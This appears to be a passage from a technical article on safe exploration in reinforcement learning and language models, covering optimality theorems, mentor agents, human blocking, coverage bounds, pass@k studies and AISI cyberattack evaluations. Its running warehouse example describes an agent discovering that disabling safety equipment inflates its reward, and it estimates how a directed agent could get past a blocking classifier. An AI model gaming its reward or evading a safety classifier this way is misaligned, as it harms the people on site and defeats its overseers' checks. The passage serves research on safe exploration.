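Cohen and colleagues prove that traps are a serious problem even for an agent with a much weaker guarantee. Their agent acts in one endless run without resets, and its environment could be any computable one. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent's *value* $V^\pi$ is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $V^*$ is the value that the best policy could achieve from the same point.

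An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between the two disappears with probability 1:

$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to time $t$. The agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if only the average gap disappears:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^*(h_k) - V^\pi(h_k)\right] \to 0$$

For example, an agent that chose badly only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on could be weakly but not strongly optimal, because it would never stop making mistakes, but they would make up a shrinking share of its steps.

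Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from where it is now. An agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Even so, meeting either definition requires enough exploration to be dangerous.

The theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, called *No Heaven*, which is that the agent's value does not approach 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all the time that matters to it. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. "Inaccessible" means that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity with at least some fixed chance of causing the event. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.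 Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could no longer do anything fatal would have lost much of its ability to act.

The proof works by showing that the agent has to try everything:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan $n$ times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity.
2. Imagine another environment that is exactly the same, except that the next attempt at the plan brings the maximum reward forever.
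3. The agent never makes that attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments, and it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the imagined environment, the best possible value is 1 whenever the agent could complete the plan. Its actual value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven assumption, so the gap never disappears.
5. The imagined environment is computable, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all.

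An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often if the opportunity to try it keeps recurring. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\epsilon$ each time, the agent's chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is about 0.005% after 10,000 attempts. The same result holds for weakly optimal agents, except that opportunities for destruction may keep arising if they become rare enough.

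Agents of this kind exist, at least in theory. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed one, called Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. An earlier impossibility proof covered only deterministic policies. A stochastic policy can explore with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, so exploration becomes ever rarer but never ends.

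The theorem gives no timescale, and it does not apply to PPO or DQN, which are not guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. We therefore can't use it to predict whether an ordinary training run will find the warehouse's bad sequence. It does show that we can't require a safe explorer both to perform optimally in the long run in every possible environment and never to take a fatal action that it can keep reaching.

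### When beliefs stop an agent from exploring

A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected reward can avoid this fate because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives either 0 forever or 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. The agent initially considers these two cases equally likely, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the uncertain action once at the start, and switching to it for good if it gives 1, has an expected value of 0.5875, which beats 0.5. But if the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets 0, another try later is worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring.

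Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some priors can prevent an agent from exploring at all. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy $\pi$, they construct a *dogmatic prior* that assigns a large weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates from $\pi$.

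As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the normal environment and the punishing one predict the same observations, so experience never changes their relative probabilities. The agent gives the punishing environment a probability of $1/(1+\epsilon)$, so departing from $\pi$ is worth at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent assigns a 91% probability to departing meaning zero reward forever, and departing is worth at most 0.091. If following $\pi$ is worth more than 0.1, the agent never departs.

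If the warehouse agent had a dogmatic prior in favour of ordinary work, it would never try the bad sequence, but it would also never try a better way to stack boxes. A dogmatic prior in favour of the bad sequence would be just as hard to overturn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to more classes of environment. Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, and they note that in ergodic environments, a Bayesian agent that becomes far-sighted enough over time does learn to act optimally. But where a mistake might be permanent, how much a Bayesian agent explores depends heavily on its prior.

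Adding exploration to the Bayesian agent overcomes a bad prior, but it also brings back the danger of irreversible mistakes. Leike and Hutter point out that one such agent, BayesExp, has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores only by handing control to a mentor, who might be a person or an existing agent that the designers trust. The rest of the time, it takes the actions with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor for the next few steps.

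If Mentee's horizon does not keep growing, then with probability 1, its chance of handing over control goes to zero and its value becomes at least as high as the mentor's. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep handing over control with more than some fixed probability, because it would then gain infinite information. Eventually it predicts accurately what would happen if it followed the mentor, and it follows the mentor's policy itself unless it expects to do better.

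The researchers tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in only 6.7% of steps.

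This guarantee makes only the exploration safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could still lead Mentee into disaster when it acts on its own beliefs. In the warehouse, a supervisor acting as mentor would keep the bad sequence out of the exploratory steps. But if Mentee's model wrongly predicted that opening a safety panel would speed up the work, Mentee could still open it. Mentee also has no guarantee of finding improvements that the mentor never tries.

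### Blocking dangerous actions

Another approach is to let the agent explore while a person blocks actions that look dangerous. William Saunders and colleagues tested this on Atari games in 2017. A person watched the agent and blocked catastrophic actions for about four hours, then a classifier trained on those decisions took over. In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, where the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the method prevented all of them without harming the agent's learning. In *Road Runner*, where they were more complex, it only reduced their number, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. Saunders and colleagues also estimated that harder environments would need an impractical amount of human labour.

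The same error rate matters much more with directed exploration. Suppose a classifier catches the last step of the warehouse's bad sequence 999 times out of 1,000. An agent that chooses actions uniformly at random would complete the sequence about once in 244 million shifts without the classifier, and about once in 244 billion with it. A directed agent that can see its progress might reach the last step in every shift. If it counts a blocked action as untried, the action will still look promising, so the agent will keep trying it and have a 63% chance of getting past the classifier within 1,000 shifts. Designers can reduce this risk by recording a blocked action as tried and giving it a low reward.

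Blocking also requires someone to recognise the danger in time. When people can do this, Cohen and colleagues consider blocking better than their own agent, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. But some dangerous sequences are too complex or unfamiliar for a person to recognise. If each of the 12 steps in the warehouse looked harmless, a supervisor might approve them all. She could still be a safe mentor, because she would be very unlikely to choose those 12 steps herself.

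## How pretraining decides what a language model tries

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action and a full response is an episode. Yang and colleagues point out that the next situation is the text so far plus the new token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Every environment factor in the formula for a trajectory's probability is therefore 1, unless the model also uses tools or controls something outside the text.

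With so many options, uniform exploration would almost never produce acceptable text. Suppose that at every position in a 500-token page, 100 of the 100,000 tokens would be acceptable. A model choosing uniformly would write an acceptable page with probability $(1/1000)^{500}$, or 1 in $10^{1500}$. Even for a 20-token sentence, the probability would be only 1 in $10^{60}$.

Reinforcement learning on language models works because it starts from a *base model*, which has already learned to predict human text and writes coherent pages nearly every time. Any exact page is still very improbable. If the model gives each token of a 500-token page a probability of 0.7, the whole page has a probability of about 1 in $10^{77}$. But a vast number of differently worded pages make the same argument or carry out the same plan. Exploration depends on the total probability of all the texts that lead to the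 same behaviour.

Pretraining also links choices that an untrained agent would make separately. Suppose a language model runs the warehouse and writes a short plan before each shift. Once in 1,000 shifts, it writes a plan to disable the safety equipment, and it then makes each of the 12 required choices with probability 0.9. The bad sequence occurs about once in 3,500 shifts, compared with once in 244 million for an agent that chooses uniformly at random. If the model would write such a plan only once in 10 billion shifts, the sequence is effectively unreachable in a run of a million shifts, even though it still requires only 12 choices.

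Adding noise to the tokens has little effect on which plans the model tries. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) explain that random changes to tokens mostly produce incoherent text, while sampling only from probable tokens often gives the same idea in different words.

### The coverage coefficient

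Theorists measure how well a base model is placed to find good responses by its *coverage*, meaning how much probability it already gives to them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the *coverage coefficient* as

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response and $\pi^*$ the optimal policy. A large coefficient means poor coverage. If the coefficient is 1,000, the optimal policy makes some response 1,000 times as likely as the base model does.

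"Optimal" has a particular meaning here. Many training runs subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so the policy maximises

$$J(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tie. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's base probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

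In the warehouse, let the base model produce the bad sequence with probability $p$ and ordinary work otherwise, with a reward difference of 99. Then

$$C = \frac{e^{99/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{99/\beta}}$$

which is close to whichever is smaller, $1/p$ or $e^{99/\beta}$.

| Base model's probability of the bad sequence | $\beta$ | Optimal policy's probability | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
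| 1 in a million | 10 | 2% | 19,500 |
| 1 in a million | 5 | 99.7% | 997,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 | 0.002% | 19,900 |
| 1 in a billion | 5 | 28% | 284 million |

With the stronger tie, even the optimal policy rarely uses the bad sequence, because the reward does not make up for moving so far from the base model. With the weaker tie, it uses the sequence often, and the coefficient approaches the average number of attempts the base model would need to produce the sequence once.

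### A lower bound on sampling

Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm has to draw at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{C,\ \exp\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

responses to find a near-optimal policy, where $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward. The second term is also the largest value $C$ can take. The bound covers directed exploration as well as undirected, so a cleverer exploration rule cannot get round it.

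The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that the algorithm must find. The base model gives this response very little probability, and so does nearly every other policy the algorithm could sample from. The algorithm can either draw about $C$ responses from the base model to find it, or search for a policy that makes it more likely. The number of policies to search grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a response.

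The result assumes *linear softmax* policies, which multiply the base model's probability for each response by the exponential of a weighted sum of the response's features. This would describe a language model in which training changes only the last layer. The theorem also requires enough features to rule out the search over policies. Its exponential term is $\exp(1/(2\beta))$ when the maximum reward is 1. It makes an exception for algorithms that query the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses.

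The bound also assumes that the algorithm gets every response by sampling from the model, so it doesn't cover demonstrations written by a person or hints that change the prompt. Because the bound is a worst-case result, it shows that some problems are this hard, but not that any particular reward exploit is one of them.

### Why rewards can be few when samples are many

Sampling a response takes computing time, while finding out its reward may require a human judgement or a long test. Foster and colleagues show that the number of reward evaluations can stay small even when the number of samples is large.

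Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. An algorithm that knows the rewards of a few dozen suitably different responses can estimate all 20 weights, and then predict the reward of a response it has never tested. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, works in this way:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model.
2. It asks for the rewards of a pair only if the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs did not cover.
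3. It fits the weights to the rewards it has received.
4. It draws more responses from the base model, keeps those the fitted weights favour, asks for their rewards and fits the weights again.

The number of reward queries depends on the number of features and the accuracy required, not on $C$. But the algorithm has to generate a good response before it can use one, so the number of samples grows with $C$.

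The usual training methods do not make this separation. Online DPO, for example, samples two responses from the current policy and learns from the difference in their rewards. The number of rewards it needs can be as high as the number of samples the sampling bound requires. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm cannot keep both numbers low merely by adding an exploration bonus to the training objective. The algorithm also needs extra sampling and selection, like that in SpannerSampling.

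Exploring step by step can reduce the number of samples needed, because it replaces the coefficient for whole responses with one for single tokens. If the base model gave each correct step of the warehouse's bad sequence a probability of one fifth, the coefficient for the whole sequence would be up to 244 million, but the one for each step would be at most 5. This reduction requires that the algorithm can return to any partial response, and that a weighted sum of known features gives the value of continuing from there. In the warehouse as described, completing 11 correct steps earns no more reward than completing none, so a step-by-step search has nothing to guide it unless the features already reveal progress.

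### pass@1 against pass@k

Researchers have studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything that the base model could not already do. Most of this work uses *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks whether a maths answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Researchers measure success with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-s)^k$, as for any rare trajectory.

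A trained model can have a higher pass@1 than its base model but a lower pass@256. Suppose the base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.05. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, the model solves 70 of the problems with probability 0.9 and the other 30 with probability 0.0001. Its pass@1 has risen to 63%, but its pass@256 has fallen to about 71%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across maths, programming and visual reasoning. For maths, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama with 8 billion) with versions trained with GRPO. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of difficult quantitative problems, the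 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tested six, including PPO and GRPO, and with each the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly. Adding a weak penalty for diverging from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, though one might expect such a penalty to protect the model's range. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature to match the base model's entropy did not close the gap either.

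*Distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's responses, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every $k$. This fits the sampling bound, because the stronger model supplies responses that the smaller one would have taken very long to find by sampling.

Lucky guesses are a problem for these comparisons. Answers in AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even a model that guessed uniformly would almost certainly hit the right one within 8,192 attempts. A base model with more varied answers gets more of these lucky hits. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved. On AIME the figure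 was 5 of 6, with one more case unclear. Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the programming results show it too and a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

They go further and conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, but the evidence for this is weaker. One test measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's responses, and it used only two AIME problems.

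### Problems gained and lost

Pass@k is an average over problems, so it stays the same if a model learns to solve ten problems and loses the ability to solve ten others. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore counted, before and after training, how many problems each model solved at least once. They used up to 8,192 attempts per problem for most of the maths comparisons and up to 16,384 for a collection of logic puzzles and games.

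| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

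Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of this is sampling noise, since a problem a model solves once in several thousand attempts can easily be solved in one test and missed in the next. But noise alone would make gains and losses about equally common, so it could explain 23 losses against 16 gains but not 175 against 48.

The losses can build up during training. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 training steps. On a set of olympiad problems, the number of problems gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at the end, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. On two other sets, the model was ahead of its starting point for part of the run but finished behind it.

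Supervised training from the same starting point did better on this measure. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on one dataset in two ways. Supervised training maintained or increased the number of problems solved on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reduced it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36% for the supervised model, but with 256 attempts it solved 55%, compared with 67%.

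An entropy bonus may not prevent a model's answers from becoming less varied, because its wording can become more varied at the same time. In ProRL, the average uncertainty about the next token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during training, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

### Zero successes is not zero probability

Both sets of results depend on what it means for a base model to be unable to solve a problem. Like other policy networks, a language model gives a correct response a probability that may be tiny but is not zero. Yue and colleagues note that even uniform sampling would find a correct solution if $k$ were astronomically large.

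A run of failures only puts an upper limit on the success rate. If a model fails $k$ times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about $3/k$.

| Attempts without a success | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 256 | 1 in 86 |
| 1,024 | 1 in 342 |
| 8,192 | 1 in 2,735 |
| 16,384 | 1 in 5,470 |

A training run can make many more attempts in total than a test makes on each problem. Suppose 1,000 similar problems each have a success rate of 1 in 10,000. A test with 1,024 attempts per problem would find no success on about 900 of them. If training made 160 attempts at each problem, it would collect about 16 successes in total, and the model might apply what it learned from those to the rest. If it did, a later test would show hundreds of newly solved problems, even though the base model could have solved each of them within a realistic amount of sampling.

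Reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common, but researchers disagree about how rare it can be at the start. In the warehouse, finding no bad sequences in a pass@k test of 1,024 shifts would be poor evidence that a run of a million shifts would be safe. If a bad sequence occurred in 1 in 10,000 shifts, the test would miss it about 90% of the time, while the run would produce it about 100 times.

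### Prolonged training, warm-up and composition

ProRL argues that training can expand what a model can do if it runs long enough and covers enough kinds of task. The study used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with changes meant to keep the model's responses varied. It also periodically replaced the base model in the penalty term with the current policy. In Foster and colleagues' terms, each replacement lets the policy move away from its starting point by another factor of up to $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, so the original base model no longer limits how far the policy can move over the whole run.

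Wu and colleagues' measurements partly support this. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring the points of a 20-point graph, ProRL solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they report. On a harder graph-colouring task, ProRL was correct 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the base model overtook ProRL, solving 40% of the problems within 1,024 attempts while ProRL solved 30%. The base model also led on AIME 2024, by 93% to 83% at 8,192 attempts, but that is a difference of three questions out of 30, which lucky guesses could produce.

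Of the 48 newly solved problems, 39 were outside maths. The base model had already solved most of the maths problems at these budgets, so fewer remained to be solved.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built the DELTA benchmark to study problems with no initial successes. It contains families of synthetic programming tasks, including some that the starting model fails in every one of many attempts. With all-or-nothing reward, GRPO gets no signal from these tasks. The researchers therefore started by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, much like the intermediate rewards in the warehouse, and later switched to all-or-nothing reward. On some families, the model then went through a long period with hardly any full successes before its accuracy rose sharply.

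A model may also reach new behaviour by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented text-editing functions, then used reinforcement learning to train it to combine them. The model learned to handle longer combinations than it had seen in training.

A long sequence can be much easier to find when it is made up of procedures the model knows from pretraining than when it is an arbitrary code of the same length. Suppose the warehouse's bad sequence has 12 steps, which make up three familiar procedures, such as opening a panel, running a diagnostic and restarting a controller. If the model picks each procedure with probability 1 in 20 and carries out each step correctly with probability 0.9, it completes the sequence about once in 28,000 shifts.

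These findings can be reconciled with those of Yue and colleagues. Their maths experiments used all-or-nothing reward on the kinds of problems that base models already know well, and there is little reason to expect such training to produce new methods. New methods are more likely with partial credit, longer training and unfamiliar tasks. The experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much larger models or training runs.

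### Widening the search

Several methods published in 2026 try to make language models explore a wider range of behaviour during training. The simplest change is to where an attempt starts. In *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026) resume failed attempts from a point partway through, much like the restarts of Hu and colleagues. Their method favours late points, which ordinary sampling seldom reaches, but also estimates how likely the model is to recover from each one. With a half-billion-parameter model, it scored 67.7% on GSM8K. GRPO, which starts every attempt from the beginning, scored 64.1% with 8 attempts per problem and 66.2% with 64, so most of the extra attempts added little.

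Dilkes and colleagues change the prompt instead. In each group of eight attempts, five prompts include different general instructions, such as to look for symmetry in the problem, and three include none. The model also learns to reproduce the correct responses without the instructions. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 24.4% with DAPO to 25.6%, a relative gain of 5%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it fell from 36.1% to 34.5%.

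The difference between the two models matches the instructions' effect on each model before training. The instructions raised the small model's pass@256 from 51% to 54% and lowered the larger model's from 63% to 56%. Developers can therefore check with little compute whether a set of instructions widens the search before starting a training run. The larger model's results also show another weakness of pass@k. The model reached its length limit in 22% of its responses before training and 1% after, so some of its early failures were unfinished answers.

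### Rewarding varied sets of answers

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, change what earns reward. Their method scores a set of $n$ responses together:

$$f = (\text{average reward}) \times \frac{\text{number of distinct strategies}}{n}$$

A second language model sorts the responses by strategy. Four correct answers that all use the same strategy score $1 \times 1/4 = 0.25$, while two correct and two incorrect answers that use four different strategies score $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. An incorrect answer can therefore become more likely if it adds a new strategy to a set that also contains correct answers.

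The Poly-EPO paper compares three ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on maths problems: Poly-EPO, GRPO, and GRPO with a separate diversity bonus. It reports pass@k gains of up to 20% for Poly-EPO. Pass@k for both GRPO methods fell below the base model's from as early as $k = 32$. Under GRPO, the number of distinct strategies among correct answers began to fall after about 200 training steps, whereas under Poly-EPO it kept rising.

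But the score is a product, so a set with no correct answers gets zero however varied it is. If every attempt at a problem fails, every set scores zero and the model learns nothing, as with GRPO. The method is better suited to keeping several known solutions in use than to finding the first one. In the warehouse, ordinary work already earns a reward, so this limit would not apply. The method would favour a mixture of rewarded routines over a single one, and the model would keep trying unusual plans for longer.

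### Exploring over strategies

In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), the model states a strategy before each action. It samples the strategy at a high temperature and the rest of the response at a lower one, so it varies what it tries to do but still does it competently. When an attempt fails, the model sometimes receives the failed strategy and an instruction to criticise it and propose another. This makes the search partly directed, because the prompt includes what has already been tried.

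One test shows why the level at which randomness is applied matters. A model controlling a phone had to open a menu to change a file's extension. Ordinary sampling produced 16 taps at slightly different points on the file name. Sampling with strategies spread the taps over several parts of the screen, and one of them opened the menu.

On a set of hard programming problems used for training, the 4-billion-parameter base model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. Strategy-guided exploration reached an average success rate of 73% on the same problems, compared with 64% for the best competing method. A model that averages 73% must solve at least 73% of the problems, so the model trained with strategy-guided exploration must have learned to solve some that the base model had missed. Its success rate also exceeded the share of tasks the base model solved at least once on a household robot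 task, but not on phone control or on tasks that involve calling other software.

The method also did better on tasks that were not in the training set:

| Success rate on unseen tasks | Before training | GRPO | Strategy-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone control | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household robot | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Calling other software | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

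GRPO also used the prompt that asks for a strategy, so the difference comes from the mixed temperatures and the reflection on earlier attempts. A novelty bonus based on random network distillation did worse than plain GRPO on the programming problems. The bonus rewards unfamiliar text, and changing a program's variable names may make it unfamiliar without changing what it does.

The gains depend on how well the model can already plan. With a 600-million-parameter model, success on the hardest programming problems stayed close to zero with or without strategies. Pretraining still limits the search, but now through the strategies the model can generate and carry out rather than the exact action sequences it tends to produce.

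Asking for varied strategies could make the warehouse's bad sequence much more likely. Suppose such requests raise the frequency of plans to disable the safety equipment from once in 1,000 shifts to once in 50. If the model then makes each of the 12 choices with probability 0.9, it completes the sequence about once in 177 shifts. A model that can describe such a plan may also be able to predict how the plan would affect the people on the warehouse floor.

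## Agents that can foresee what an untried action would bring

An agent that learns only by trial and error finds out what an action does only after taking it. An agent that can predict results might find the warehouse's bad sequence without having tried it, because it could work out that the counter would record 100. But it might also foresee the sequence's other effects and avoid it. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, and much of the disagreement is about whether a trained agent would choose its actions by the reward it predicts.

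### Planning with a world model

A *world model* is anything that predicts the next situation and the reward from the current situation and an action. With an accurate one, an agent can find good behaviour by calculation alone. The basic operation is *value backup*, which works out what a situation is worth from the situations that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + V(s') \,\right]$$

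Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$, and $s'$ is the situation it leads to. *Value iteration* repeats this calculation for every situation until the values stop changing.

Suppose each situation in the warehouse is defined by the number of the current decision and whether every choice so far matches the bad sequence. That makes 23 situations, with five actions in each. In the first sweep, the agent calculates that the right twelfth choice earns 100, so the situation just before it is worth 100. In the second sweep, it passes this value back to the situation before the eleventh choice. After 12 sweeps, or 1,380 small calculations, the value reaches the start of the shift, and the agent can carry out the whole sequence on its first real attempt.

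Value iteration has to list every situation, which is impossible in a game like Go. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, instead searches forwards from the current position. It runs many simulated continuations, and at each position in a simulation it picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value of the simulations that took this action, $P$ is the probability that a neural network gives the action before any search, $N$ counts simulations, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every action that led there. After hundreds of simulations, the program plays a move the search favoured. Training then raises the probability that the network gives to such moves.

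In the policy-gradient methods described earlier, the agent had to sample a success before training could reinforce it, but AlphaZero can make a rare move more likely because of continuations it has only simulated.

But tree search does not make every sequence easy to find. Suppose a planner in the warehouse has a perfect world model, runs 800 simulations before each decision, and has nothing to indicate which option is better. A tree covering four decisions with five options each has 780 positions, so the planner can look about four decisions ahead. Its search reaches the reward of 100 only after it has made the first eight choices correctly by chance, which happens about once in 390,625 shifts if it chooses uniformly until then. Without planning, finding the reward would take about 625 times as long. The network's preferences also narrow the search. If $P$ is 0.001 for a required action,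 800 simulations may never try it.

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game as its world model. Its successor, MuZero, learns a world model from its own games and plans with it. A warehouse agent like MuZero would learn its world model from the shifts it had worked. If the safety equipment had been on in all of them, the world model would have no data on what the counter does when the equipment is off, and it would probably predict ordinary output. The planner would then overlook the bad sequence. To predict the reward of 100 correctly, the world model would have to generalise from something else it had learned.

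### Reasoning in text

Language models have much more to generalise from. Their pretraining text describes what happened when many people tried things, so engineers may have described an action the model has never tried in manuals and accident reports that it was trained on.

A language model can also reason backwards from a goal, as value backup does, without listing every situation. It might write that a higher reading requires more boxes to pass the counter, that the safety equipment limits the boxes' speed, and that a certain panel controls the equipment. Those three steps could replace most of the search among 244 million sequences, but the model would still have to carry out each action correctly.

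Such a model can consider a plan without carrying it out. Suppose it considers 50 plans before each shift, and 1 in 10,000 of them involves disabling the safety equipment. The model then considers such a plan about once in 200 shifts, or about 5,000 times in a million shifts. How often it carries one out depends on how it judges the plan.

### Evidence from a 32-step test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how well models complete long sequences of actions. A full attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6,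 averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a higher success rate for a newer version of Mythos Preview and describes the tests as requiring sustained planning.

AISI later built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

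| Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

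If all 32 steps of The Last Ones had the same independent chance of success, 3 successes in 10 attempts would imply about 96% per step, and 6 in 10 about 98%. These figures are rough, because 3 successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the computing power used during an attempt, with no sign of levelling off.

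However, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones, which the evaluators use to score progress. A model may be able to reach each step through many different series of actions. AISI describes its networks as expert-built chains without active defenders. The results are therefore much better evidence about sequences in which an agent can build on partial progress than about the version of the warehouse where 11 correct choices look the same as none.

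AISI also gave the models their objective, whereas an agent in the warehouse would have to come up with the idea of disabling the safety equipment on its own. And the developers may have trained the models on similar exercises, in which case practice would explain part of their success.

Zero Energy is better evidence that the models can find new routes, because its designers had not deliberately included one. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI saw both models form and test their own hypotheses and adapt to unfamiliar problems. However, a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what their public versions would do.

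### Turner's argument that real agents do not try everything

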